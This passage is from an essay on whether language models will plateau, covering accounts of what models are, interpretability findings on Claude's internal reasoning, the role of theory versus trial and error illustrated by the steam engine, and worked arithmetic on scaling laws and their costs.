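The Berkeley psychologists Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, also treat language models as imitators, but their argument doesn't depend on the models matching the skill of individual writers. They class language models with writing, print and libraries, as tools that help people pass on what they know. Gopnik later developed a fuller version with the political scientist Henry Farrell, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), they call it "fundamentally misconceived" to discuss these models as intelligent agents.

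The word "social" refers to institutions such as markets and bureaucracies, which reduce a huge amount of information to something people can use. The price of wheat, for example, reflects what thousands of farmers and bakers know, but nobody thinks the price itself understands wheat. On this account, a language model does something similar with the formulas, conventions and stereotypes of human writing.

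Farrell (2025), in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, explains that he and his colleagues expect limits because useful innovation comes mainly from trying things out in the world and learning from the result. A child can find out what makes a toy light up by pressing the buttons one by one, while a language model has only what other people wrote about their toys. Farrell points to research in which children did better than language models at discovering new causal relationships, but this research is from 2023, so it is weak evidence about current models.

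Big Think's *Young children trounce large language models in a simple problem-solving task* predicts, for example, that if birds were the only things that flew, a language model asked to design a flying machine would never come up with an airplane. The Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation* reports Yiu as saying that models can summarize conventional wisdom but can't improve on it the way a young human can.

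A larger model would therefore be a better library. It might change society as much as printing did, but it would still depend on people for discoveries, and scaling would not turn it into an agent. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) continue to argue that anyone who expects large models to develop their own motives misunderstands what kind of thing they are.

Some people who use the label expect different limits. Farrell describes a rival version by the literary scholar Leif Weatherby, who thinks the important properties of language don't depend on its connection to the world. If he is right, a model loses little by having only text. Ted Underwood, whose understanding of the technology is broadly similar, hopes that models of culture will help people find new genres and ways of thinking. The comparison with libraries implies a ceiling only when combined with the claim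 that discovery needs contact with the world.

That claim fits pretrained models much better than the agents that companies now build from them. A coding agent experiments whenever it runs a program and reads the error message, and reinforcement learning can make what it learns last. Gopnik told Big Think that AI systems would need "active, curious intervention and experimentation on the real world" to innovate, and a test suite or a proof checker provides a small part of that.

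Defenders can reply that a test suite is a very orderly environment, that people choose the tasks, and that the learning normally stops when the company releases the model. This is reasonable, but it narrows the prediction. Models should make discoveries first in mathematics and programming, because a computer can supply all the feedback. Progress should be slower in fields where somebody has to grow cells or interview people to test an idea.

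### Patterns without the process behind them

Suppose somebody has to give the next number after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. If each number is double the last, the answer is 32. But these are also the most pieces you can cut a disc into by joining 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points on its edge with straight lines, and with six points the answer is 31. Both processes fit the five numbers perfectly, so the numbers alone don't show which process produced them.

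In *Epicycles All The Way Down*, the blogger Rohit Krishnan distinguishes patterns from their "generators", the processes that produce them. Any pattern has many possible generators, and training finds something that fits, which may not be the true one. Krishnan thinks language models face this problem everywhere. Ancient astronomers faced it too when they predicted the planets' positions by adding small circles, called epicycles, to the planets' circular paths. Each addition improved the fit without bringing them closer to the law of gravity.

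Krishnan supports this with a mathematical result called Gold's theorem. Roughly, if a learner sees only examples of what a process produces, and none of what it doesn't, no method is guaranteed to find the right process within a rich enough class. He also trained small transformers to predict elementary cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells that a computer updates repeatedly. Each cell's new state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbors, so the whole rule can be written in eight entries. Krishnan reports that the transformers had trouble learning the rules.

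He also cites research in which a model learned to predict planetary orbits from observations, but only approximately, and without finding the underlying law. He adds in a footnote that the research shows the network did not learn the law from ordinary next-token training, which doesn't mean it couldn't have represented the law.

On this account, larger models will cover more cases and make fewer silly mistakes, but developers will have to keep fixing unusual cases. Krishnan expects machines that can do any existing human job but can't adapt to every new job that people think up. His view is similar to Ruthenis's view that models memorize separate points, but Krishnan accepts that models sometimes find the generator if they see enough varied data. He also thinks chains of thought help, because a model can try out a wrong idea and reject it, which supplies the negative examples that the learner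 in Gold's theorem lacks. But the model also learned its habits of reasoning from data, so the same problem applies to them.

Gold's theorem is weaker evidence than it looks. It shows that success is not guaranteed, but people had no guarantee either, yet they learned the law of gravity from a finite number of observations. Success depends on whether a learner prefers simple explanations, and Krishnan grants that neural networks have some built-in preferences of this sort.

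At least one network has also clearly found the generator. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a tiny transformer on addition that wraps around at 113, as the hours on a clock wrap around at 12. At first the model memorized the sums it had seen and failed on new ones. After much more training, it suddenly began to get the new ones right. The researchers examined it and found a general method that turned addition into rotation around a circle. Krishnan could answer that human life has far more rules than addition, which has one neat rule. So his account is most plausible as a claim about how often models find the right process, and nobody has a good estimate of that for large models.

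### A general learner, and "only the next word"

Supporters of the last account think that finding the right process is often the best way to predict. For example, a model needs to keep track of the keys, the bag and Tom to reliably complete the text "Anna put her keys in the blue bag and gave the bag to Tom, who drove to Leeds. Her keys are now in". Yudkowsky quotes Sutskever as saying that learning to predict text means learning to predict "the causal processes of which the text is a shadow".

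If this is right, then as loss falls, a model's internal picture of the world should become broader and more accurate, and nothing special should happen when it reaches human level. The main objection is Ruthenis's point that a model may be able to lower its loss more easily by learning more facts. The account also leaves open how much computation or data the next improvement will take.

A more common objection is that a language model "only predicts the next word". This accurately describes pretraining, but it leaves largely open what a model has learned to do. One program could predict the next entry in a multiplication table by looking it up, and another by multiplying. Both would get the same score on this task, but only the second could continue past the end of the table.

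In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander compares pretraining to evolution. He points out that evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a math problem thinks about the math. He also argues that much of human learning consists of predicting what one will see and hear next.

His best example is a task that is purely next-token prediction. Some text has lines of a fixed width, so a model has to predict where each line will break. Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a spiral-like curve in six dimensions, and compares it with the line's width by a kind of rotation. Nobody designed this method, and one could not guess it from the phrase "predicts the next word".

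*LLMs are weird, man* makes the same point from an engineer's perspective. Anyone with the right training can explain exactly how an ordinary computer stores the number two, but nobody can explain how Claude represents the concept of two, even though people at Anthropic built Claude and know how they trained it.

Alexander suggests that a model's thinking probably looks like a world model, much as a person's does. The evolution analogy can't establish this, because if we can't infer what computation a model learned from its training task, we can't infer that the computation is a good one either. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post similarly objects that his argument shows the training task is prediction, but he makes a claim in his title about what the models are. Researchers have to examine the models' internals to learn more.

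### What researchers have found inside

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Individual neurons in such a model are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated tasks. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for part of the network, built from 30 million "features" that often correspond to recognizable concepts. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others. They then changed the corresponding activity in the original model and checked whether the output changed as expected.

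The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found activity for "Texas" between the question and the answer, and when they replaced it with activity for "California", the model answered "Sacramento". So the model was using a middle step and had not simply memorized that "Austin" goes with such a sentence, though the researchers also found a shortcut working alongside that step.

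Another prompt asked for a rhyming couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line. Suppressing them changed how the line was likely to end. Although it was trained to produce one word at a time, the model had learned to choose some rhymes in advance. The researchers found planned words in about half the poems they examined.

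Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) looked more generally for reasoning steps that a model doesn't write out. It describes a tool that finds, for each word in Claude's vocabulary, the pattern of internal activity that makes Claude more likely to use that word later. The researchers averaged this effect over a thousand texts to separate Claude's general readiness to mention a concept from the concept's role in any one sentence. They call the resulting set of patterns the J-space.

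Researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and its answer was 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but the researchers found a pattern for "spider" partway through the computation. When they swapped it for the pattern for "ant", the answer changed to 6. They also swapped the pattern for "France" for the one for "China" in questions about France's capital, language, continent and currency, and all four answers changed to the correct ones for China. If the model had stored a separate pattern for each type of question, one swap should have changed at most one answer.

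The researchers then removed the strongest J-space activity. Claude still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in a passage about as well as before. Its performance on multi-step reasoning problems fell almost to zero, and it wrote summaries and rhyming poems worse than a much smaller model. In another test, they gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French". Claude then said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in it, but when asked to continue the passage, it did so in perfect Spanish.

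These results partly support both Krishnan and his opponents. Much of what Claude does, including most of what makes it sound intelligent, doesn't seem to need the flexible part. But the flexible part exists, and Claude needs it for the tasks that people usually describe as thinking. None of these tests required a new idea. Claude had certainly read about spiders and China, so the results show that it can combine knowledge through reusable steps, which is the third method that Abreu and colleagues describe.

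These studies explain only a small part of how models behave. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are these successes. Even in those cases, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms. Anthropic acknowledged that the method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short, simple prompts.

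The J-space makes up less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity and holds a few dozen concepts at a time. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* adds that the basic tool finds only concepts that fit in a single token, and that the tool's output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the network. Removing the J-space shows which tasks depend on it, but doesn't explain how the rest of the network writes fluent Spanish.

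### Which accounts imply a ceiling

Only the imitator account implies a ceiling near human ability, and only for models that learn by copying. The version of the cultural-technology account that Farrell and Gopnik defend implies a ceiling on discovery, but that ceiling would rise if models could learn from their own experiments. Krishnan expects a limit on how well models adapt to new situations. He thinks larger models might overcome it but suspects that size alone will not be enough. The general-learner account implies no ceiling in principle, but progress could still plateau because developers could run out of data or money long before a model has learned all it can.

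Some of these disagreements could be settled with fairly little computing power. Zhang and colleagues used chess models with only 50 million parameters. Someone could train much larger ones on the same games by players rated up to 1500. If the larger models also stopped near 1500, that would support the idea that prediction yields little more than a cleaned-up average of the people in the data. If they reached 2000, that would show they had learned something about chess that those players didn't know.

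Cellular automata offer a similar test of Krishnan's view, because the experimenter knows the true rule. A model that has learned the rule should predict rows far longer than any in its training data. If larger models keep making errors on long rows, they are fitting patterns. If the errors disappear at some size, scaling can be enough for a model to learn the process. Looking inside the model at that point, as Nanda and colleagues did with theirs, would be even more informative.

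A test of the cultural-technology account requires an unfamiliar device, real or simulated, whose workings nobody has described in writing. The model would choose which switches to try and then explain how the device works. Farrell and Gopnik's account predicts that larger language models will do little to narrow the gap with children on this task, even if they are trained on much more text. If models instead improve steadily with size on devices unlike those in their training data, the comparison with a library will no longer fit.

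## Can engineers keep improving systems they do not understand?

The argument for a plateau assumes that nobody fundamentally understands language models, and that developers who lack this understanding can only optimize measurable proxies for intelligence. Whether these assumptions are true depends on what "understanding" means. People in this debate use the word in at least three senses, and researchers understand models much better in some senses than in others.

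### Three kinds of understanding

A *theory of training* would explain why adjusting billions of parameters in small steps produces a model that copes with new text. It would also predict from a model's design and data how good the model will be. An *account of a model's internals* would explain how one finished model arrives at its answers, as Anthropic's researchers did for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. A *theory of intelligence* would explain what general intelligence consists of, so that people could see what a model lacks.

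Somebody could have one of these kinds of understanding without the others. A researcher might prove that a chess program's training always leads to strong play without knowing why the program prefers a particular move. Another might trace the reasons for every move and still not know whether the program lacks something that general intelligence requires.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, compare the theory of training to physics and the study of models' internals to biology. They point out that developers choose the network's design, the data, the task and the rule for updating the parameters, and can record every parameter at every step, but that these simple ingredients interact in very complicated ways. They are optimistic, but they concede that developers still use training methods discovered "largely through trial and error"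 and that theory plays little part in their daily work. They also expect a theory of training to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself, so even a complete theory might not show whether a model has common sense.

A theory of intelligence is the furthest away. As Rushing and Gomez-Lavin note, psychologists can start from abilities that people plainly have, such as speech and memory, and look for their causes. Researchers who study language models have no such starting point, so they don't know which abilities to test for. Sceptics have suggested that models lack several abilities, including continual learning and staying on target through long tasks. But they identified these by watching models fail, and no theory shows that the list is complete.

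The first premise is therefore mostly true of models' internals and of intelligence, but only partly true of training. The argument for a plateau depends mainly on the lack of a theory of intelligence, because developers with such a theory would know what to build next.

### Why progress might need theory

One reason to expect trouble is that trial and error uses up the easy gains first. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) retested well-known improvements to language models by changing one component at a time in a small model. Most of the changes reduced the computation needed to reach a given loss by less than half. Small improvements can also add up to less than their separate gains suggest. Multiplying those gains, including the gain from replacing an older network design, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement in efficiency, but the combination achieved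 only 7.9-fold, presumably because some of the changes fix the same weaknesses.

A stand-in measure is also riskier when nobody knows why it tracks the real thing. Doctors know that an ice bath can lower a patient's temperature without curing the infection, because they know what causes fevers. AI developers have no comparable account of how loss is related to generality, so they may not notice when they reduce a model's loss without making it more general.

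Some technologies seem to have needed theory first. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren et al., 2026), a survey of language model theory, cites the forty years between Einstein's 1905 equation relating mass and energy and the first atomic bomb in 1945. Trying one explosive after another would not have produced the bomb, because its builders had no reason to separate rare kinds of uranium until they knew that atomic nuclei could release energy. If general intelligence is like this, developers could improve language models for decades without reaching it.

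Gan and colleagues also mention that ChatGPT came 33 years after a 1989 theorem, which guarantees that a neural network can represent any continuous function. This is weaker support for theory, because the theorem gives no method for finding the right parameters, which is the hard part.

### The bitter lesson and methods that worked first

The best-known argument on the other side is that understanding has often held AI back. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that use a lot of computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge.

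He gives several examples. Most researchers in computer chess were trying to use people's understanding of the game when a program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, this time with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, but they lost to entrants that used statistical methods and much more computation. Researchers in computer vision once wrote programs to look for edges and simple shapes, and later discarded them for neural networks that learn what to look for.

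Sutton argues that when researchers build their own knowledge into a system, it helps at first and is satisfying, but "in the long run it plateaus", and a breakthrough then comes from the opposite approach. This is almost the reverse of the argument that language models will stall because nobody understands them. Sutton thinks the contents of minds are too complex for researchers to write down, so they should build only general methods that can discover this complexity. On his view, developers don't need a theory of intelligence and would probably do worse if they tried to build one in.

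Sutton's essay gives optimists about language models only limited support. He recommends search and learning because they keep improving with more computation, but he does not claim that every learning method will do so indefinitely. He also wants AI systems to make discoveries for themselves instead of storing the ones people have already made. Pretraining on human text gives a model a great deal of what people have discovered, so a sceptic could cite the essay against language models. Sutton argues against building human knowledge of chess or vision into systems, but he does not object to a mathematical theory of learning, which could make general methods work better.

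DeLong (2025) republished Sutton's essay in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* and asked which problems its lesson applies to. Sutton's examples all have clear measures of success. A chess program wins or loses, and a speech recognizer gets the words right or wrong. These examples are good evidence that computation can replace understanding where success is easy to score, but the sceptics worry about abilities that nobody knows how to score.

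Developers have even relied on gradient descent, the basic training method, in conditions where it was on the verge of failing according to standard theory. Gradient descent repeatedly moves a network's parameters a short way downhill on the loss. The learning rate, η, sets the size of each step. On a bowl-shaped curve with steepness *a*, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − η*a*. With η = 0.1 and *a* = 15, the multiplier is −0.5, so the parameter jumps across the bowl but lands closer to the bottom. With *a* = 25, the multiplier is −1.5, and every jump takes the parameter further away. Training on this curve becomes unstable when *a* exceeds 2/η, which is 20 in this example.

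In 2021, researchers training image-recognition networks found that the maximum curvature of the loss rose to about 2/η, where η is the step size, and stayed there while the loss kept falling. In 2022, Simon and colleagues proposed that the parameters' jumping back and forth pushes them towards flatter regions, which keeps the jumping from growing out of control. The experiments used a simplified form of training, but they show that engineers can succeed for years under conditions where the textbook analysis gives no reason to expect success.

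### Steam engines before thermodynamics

Steam power is a good historical test because engineers worked on it for more than a century before anyone had a theory of its limits. Thomas Newcomen built his first successful engine in 1712 to pump water out of a mine. Steam filled a cylinder, a spray of cold water condensed it, and outside air pressure pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. The spray also cooled the cylinder, so much of the next charge of steam was wasted reheating it.

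In the 1770s, John Smeaton roughly doubled the efficiency of Newcomen's steam engine by varying one part at a time and measuring the results. James Watt's separate condenser, patented in 1769, let the main cylinder stay hot and cut coal use by more than half. After 1800, Richard Trevithick and Arthur Woolf made engines that used steam at higher pressure. The French engineer Sadi Carnot published the first general theory in 1824, in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire*. In it, he credited these men and a few other English engineers with creating the steam engine, and compared its progress to the development of the modern ship from the first raft. He added that the theory of the engines was "very little understood" and that attempts to improve them were "still directed almost by chance".

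These engineers relied partly on measurement. Smeaton made careful measurements, and Watt knew the chemist Joseph Black, who had measured how much heat it takes to turn water into steam. But these measurements did not show what the best possible engine could do.

Carnot asked whether the improvements had a limit that nothing could overcome, and whether air or some other substance might work better than steam. He pictured an ideal engine that takes heat from a hot body, does some work, and passes heat on to a cold body. It can also run backwards, using the same amount of work to return the heat to the hot body. If somebody invented an engine that got more work from the same heat, part of its output could drive the ideal engine backwards and return the heat to the hot body. The rest of the work could be used, and the process could repeat forever without fuel. Carnot considered this impossible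 and concluded that no engine can beat the ideal one. The maximum depends only on the two temperatures, not on whether the engine uses steam, air or alcohol.

Later physicists turned this into a formula. The largest share of heat that an engine can convert into work is

1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For a boiler at 100°C and a condenser at 20°C, the limit is 1 − 293/373, or about 21%. For a boiler at 200°C it is about 38%. The theory therefore gave engineers a ceiling and a direction. There was no point in looking for a miraculous fluid, but there was good reason to use hotter steam. The best engines of the 1820s still turned well under a tenth of their heat into work, so the ceiling had not been what was holding them back.

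Carnot's theory had little immediate effect on engineers. According to Asimov Press, he printed 600 copies of his book at his own expense, and it was largely ignored until Émile Clapeyron drew attention to it in 1834. Carnot also wrongly believed that heat was a fluid that engines pass along without using up, but the limit he found was still correct. Norton (2022), in *How analogy helped create the new science of thermodynamics*, describes Carnot's central idea, the perfectly reversible process, as internally contradictory, because it requires a system to be in unchanging balance while it changes. So a theory can be right about a limit before anyone gets the underlying science right.

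This history counts against the general claim that trial and error soon stops producing improvements. But a mine owner wanted more water lifted per bushel of coal, and he could measure that exactly. An engine that scored better on that measure was a better engine, so Newcomen's successors never faced the problem in the second premise. The analogy also supports Carlini's point that no known law stops language models from getting there, because Carnot could call some improvements impossible only by showing that they would allow perpetual motion.

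### Where the advances in language models came from

Gundlach and colleagues tried to work out which changes made training language models more efficient up to 2023. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms had reduced the computation needed to reach the same performance by a factor of about 22,000 since 2012. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of about 3,360, made up as follows:

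| Change | How developers found it | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | Trial, guided by earlier designs | 352 times |
| A better balance between model size and data | Careful measurement | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they included | Mostly trial | 2.6 times |

An LSTM is an older network that reads text in order and must compress everything it has read into a summary of fixed size. A transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens directly. Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the switch to transformers accounts for 72% of the total. The transformer's inventors started with attention, a technique already used in machine translation, and found that a network could work without most of the components around it. They did not derive the design from a theory of intelligence.

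Researchers found the better balance between model size and training data by measurement. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI fitted scaling laws and advised developers to put most of their extra computation into bigger models. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The OpenAI group erred partly because it ran small experiments and didn't count all of the models' parameters. This work resembles Smeaton's more than Carnot's, because both groups measured what worked without explaining why.

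The clearest contribution from theory is a way of carrying settings from small models to large ones. Companies can't afford to try dozens of learning rates on their largest model. They would like to find the best one on a small model, but with ordinary methods the best learning rate changes as the network gets wider, meaning that each layer has more units. Theorists wrote the learning rate as

η = η₀ × width^c

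and asked which values of *c*, together with similar exponents for the network's other settings, would still give useful training if the network were infinitely wide. If *c* is −1, for example, doubling the width halves the learning rate. They found that every workable choice leads to one of two results. Either the features inside the network stay frozen as they were at the random start, or they change during training. Since learning new features is essential for most tasks, the theorists recommended the second, which they call the maximal update parameterization. A developer can then tune η₀ on a small model and let the formula set the learning rate for a large one.

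The method works better than the theory can explain. Simon and colleagues point out that the mathematics concerns networks of unlimited width, and that researchers have only begun to explain why the best settings stabilize so quickly in real networks. The method also saves money on tuning, but it does not help engineers identify new abilities that a model should have.

Sceptics can point out that one design change produced most of the gain measured in the efficiency study, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may depend on fundamentally new designs. The sceptics' opponents can reply that people found this design without understanding intelligence, so they might find the next one the same way. The exact figures are uncertain because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, which makes the estimates for 2023 long extrapolations, and because better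 tuning of the LSTMs might shrink the gap. The study also leaves out the training on checkable tasks that has driven much of the progress since 2024.

### How far the theory has come

Gan and colleagues call the theoretical understanding of language models "disproportionately nascent" compared with the engineering. They attribute the gap to the models' enormous size and to behavior that smaller models don't show, such as learning a new task from examples in the prompt. Their survey sorts the existing theory into six stages, from preparing data to evaluating the finished model. Most results explain something about one stage, and no single framework covers all six.

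One result in the survey concerns why a model with a vast number of parameters doesn't simply memorize its training data. Suppose a model learns *n* related tasks from *m* examples of each, and *L* is the number of bits needed to write down the solutions to all the tasks together. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its average error on new examples exceeds its error on the training examples by no more than

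√[(*L* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2*mn*)]

The number of parameters does not appear in the bound. If *L* is a million bits, there are 100 million examples in all, and δ = 5%, the gap is at most about 6 percentage points. If the tasks have a lot in common, *L* is smaller and the guarantee is stronger. This explains why learning many things together can help. But the guarantee covers only new examples of the same kind as the training examples, and the sceptics agree that models do well on those.

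For years researchers could measure how fast loss falls with more data but couldn't predict it. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) derives the rate from two properties of text.

One property is how much earlier text helps predict the next word. Ten words of context help more than two, but each further word helps less. Cagnetta and colleagues found that the uncertainty that more context could still remove shrinks roughly as *n*^−γ, where *n* is the number of tokens of context. The other property is how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens weakens with distance. The connection shrinks roughly as *n*^−β, where *n* is now the distance in tokens.

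A model has to detect these connections in a limited amount of text. With *P* tokens of training data, random noise in the statistics is about *P*^−1/2. A connection across *n* tokens stands out from the noise only if *n*^−β is larger than this, so the longest useful context is about *P*^(1/(2β)) tokens. With more data, the model can use longer contexts, and its remaining uncertainty falls. Putting the two formulas together gives

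loss above the minimum ∝ *P*^−γ/(2β)

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT models, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, which gives an exponent of about 0.185. Ten times as much data should therefore cut the excess loss by about 35%. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the exponent is 0.141 and the predicted cut is about 28%. Cagnetta and colleagues trained small models from scratch, using two common designs on the stories and one of those designs on the articles. The losses fell at close to the predicted rates.

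The prediction isn't wholly independent of the models, because nobody can count every possible context and the researchers had to estimate γ from the losses of their own best-trained models. They got consistent values from several different designs, which suggests that γ does describe the text. The theory also assumes that data is the only bottleneck and that a model quickly learns to use any context it can detect well. The tests covered contexts of a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can accept contexts of more than 100,000, and Cagnetta and colleagues say it is an open question whether the theory holds at that scale.

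This is the closest equivalent to Carnot's result for language models. Carnot's limit depends on temperatures and not on the working fluid, and here the rate of improvement depends on the text and not on the details of the network. Cagnetta and colleagues write that their work seems to indicate a fundamental limit set by the data alone. But they add that in simple artificial languages a different kind of network can do better than the formula allows, so an undiscovered design might do so with real text too. No principle like the impossibility of perpetual motion rules that out. The formula also covers only loss, so even if it held for the largest models, nobody could use it to work out what a model with a given loss can do.

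### Ignorance cuts both ways

If nobody knows what language models are, nobody can be confident that they will plateau. Similarly, a doctor who can't identify a patient's illness shouldn't promise a recovery, but can't rule one out either. This is the most serious problem with arguing that models will plateau because nobody understands what they are.

Ruthenis is 80% confident because he thinks a model's skill consists of memorized solutions and their surroundings. That is a claim to know what these systems are, and ignorance alone could not support such confidence. The more weight he gives to this view, the less he can rely on the premise that nobody understands the systems. He could answer that people often predict failures without understanding the cause, as when a driver whose car has stalled on every steep hill expects it to stall on the next one. But that prediction is reasonable only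 while the car stays the same, and developers change their models several times a year.

Optimists can extrapolate the trend in loss, which has held over a huge range of computation, but they have no similar law for generality. This ignorance should make both optimists and people who predict a plateau less certain.

To be sure of a plateau, we would have to rule out every way that developers might extend today's models, while progress continues if only one of them works. Ruthenis allows in *A Bear Case* that all that's missing might be a slight tweak to the design of language models. If so, people could argue for years about whether the tweaked system was a new approach or just the next language model.

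The sceptics' best reply is that this kind of progress needs a discovery. A company can plan to buy twice as many chips next year, but it can't plan when someone will come up with a theory like Carnot's 1824 account of heat engines. So the steady improvement of the past few years is a poor guide to when the next important idea will arrive.

But the timing of breakthroughs may depend partly on scaling. A commenter on *A Bear Case* expected growth in computation to slow sometime around 2028 to 2034, because faster scaling takes exponentially more money. The commenter argued that, to the extent that more computation makes breakthroughs likelier, they are more likely before about 2030 than after. Gundlach and colleagues found that the advantage of transformers over LSTMs grew with scale, from about 8 times to 29 times within their experiments, and they estimate that it was about 77 times at the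 scale of 2017's models. More computation might therefore make breakthroughs likelier, because some good ideas may look unimpressive, or even harmful, until somebody tries them on a large model.

AI systems might also help make the discovery. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers have a 5% chance each year of finding the missing idea, or about a 40% chance within ten years. If AI assistance doubled the yearly chance to 10%, the ten-year chance would rise to about 65%. The date would still be unpredictable, but a long wait would be much less likely.

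How much AI can help depends on whether the missing ability affects something a program can measure. If it lowers the loss or raises some other score, agents could find the right design through the kind of automated trial and error Ruthenis describes in his sleepwalking singularity, and nobody would need to understand why it worked. The engineers between Newcomen and Carnot made progress in much the same way. If the ability doesn't change any score, the agents could build the right design and discard it, because neither they nor the people running them would know how to recognize it.

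## What scaling laws predict and what they leave out

Scaling laws are the strongest evidence that bigger language models will keep improving, but they predict only loss. Optimists point out that the formulas have held over a huge range of computation. Sceptics reply that each further gain costs more to achieve than the last, and that users care about what a model can do rather than its loss. These claims are compatible, so the argument for a plateau depends on how loss relates to cost and ability.

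### The formula

The most widely used scaling law is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure how a stranger will finish the sentence "My favorite color is". A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. These two terms add up to the reducible loss. Researchers find the constants by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and choosing the values that best fit the results.

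Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so developers have to divide any increase in computation between model size and data. Suppose *a* and *b* are both 0.3, and a model has a loss of 2.00, made up of an E of 1.70 and two other terms of 0.15 each. With ten times the computation, developers do best to make the model and the data each about 3.2 times larger. Each term then shrinks by 29%, and the loss falls to about 1.91. Another tenfold increase brings it to 1.85. Using the first increase entirely on a bigger model would remove only 25% of the reducible loss. Making the model even larger could never remove more than half, because the data term would stay at 0.15.

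The best-known constants come from researchers at DeepMind, who in 2022 estimated E at 1.69, *a* at 0.34 and *b* at 0.28. Two years later, a group at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from DeepMind's charts and found that these values fitted it poorly. Their fit gave 1.82, 0.35 and 0.37. Ten times the computation removes about 30% of the reducible loss with DeepMind's exponents and 34% with Epoch's.

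The two fits differ more on how much loss is left to remove. DeepMind's model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its reducible loss was about 0.25 according to the first fit and about 0.16, more than a third lower, according to the second. Researchers can't directly measure E, the floor below which loss can't fall, and Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki counts this unknown floor among the weaknesses of perplexity as a guide.

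The constants are also specific to one recipe, meaning a network design, training method and kind of data. When developers change the recipe, loss can fall faster than the old curve predicted. This may be what happened at OpenAI, where loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's figures as confirmation that pretraining is still improving. The pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an ordinary explanation for the speed. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the improvements it had saved up, and then used computation it hadn't been able to use before.

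If gw is right, part of the fall was one-time catch-up. Either way, the recent rate can't last. If a loss of 0.76 kept falling by 0.156 a year, it would reach zero in less than five years, and a model with zero loss would have to predict every token of unfamiliar code with certainty.

### The price of reliability

In *The wall confronting large language models*, Coveney and Succi (2025), two specialists in scientific computing, argue from scaling laws that making language models reliable would take more computing power than is practical. They compare these models with Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity by averaging random samples. Its error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, an exponent of 0.5. Scientists consider this slow but often have no better method.

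For language models, Coveney and Succi use the exponents that OpenAI published in 2020, which were 0.075 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.05 for computation. Coveney and Succi generously round these up to 0.1. If error falls as a resource raised to the power −α, dividing the error by *k* takes *k*^(1/α) times as much of the resource. The table adds a row for the reducible loss in the worked example above, where the exponent for computation is 0.15.

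| Exponent | Where it comes from | To halve the error | To cut the error to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Monte Carlo simulation | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.15 | Reducible loss, computation split well | About 100 times | About 4.6 million times |
| 0.1 | Coveney and Succi's rounded figure | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |
| 0.05 | OpenAI's 2020 figure for computation | About a million times | 10^20 times |

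Coveney and Succi add that if the exponent were 0.1 and the amount of data doubled every year, the information a model got from it would double only every ten years.

Despite their paper's title, Coveney and Succi don't claim that language models have hit a wall. They define a wall as a point beyond which extra resources make the results worse. For example, a computer that estimates the slope of a curve from smaller and smaller steps reaches a wall when the added rounding error outweighs the accuracy gained from smaller steps. The scaling exponents for language models are still positive, so loss still improves with more resources. Coveney and Succi consider the debate about a wall fairly unimportant because they think the improvement is already too slow to justify the resources it takes.

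They also suggest why the exponents are so low. Networks learn by turning inputs with few extreme values into outputs with many, and estimating a quantity accurately takes far more data when rare extremes matter. Chance correlations also multiply as a dataset grows. They acknowledge that the effect of this proposed mechanism depends heavily on details of the network.

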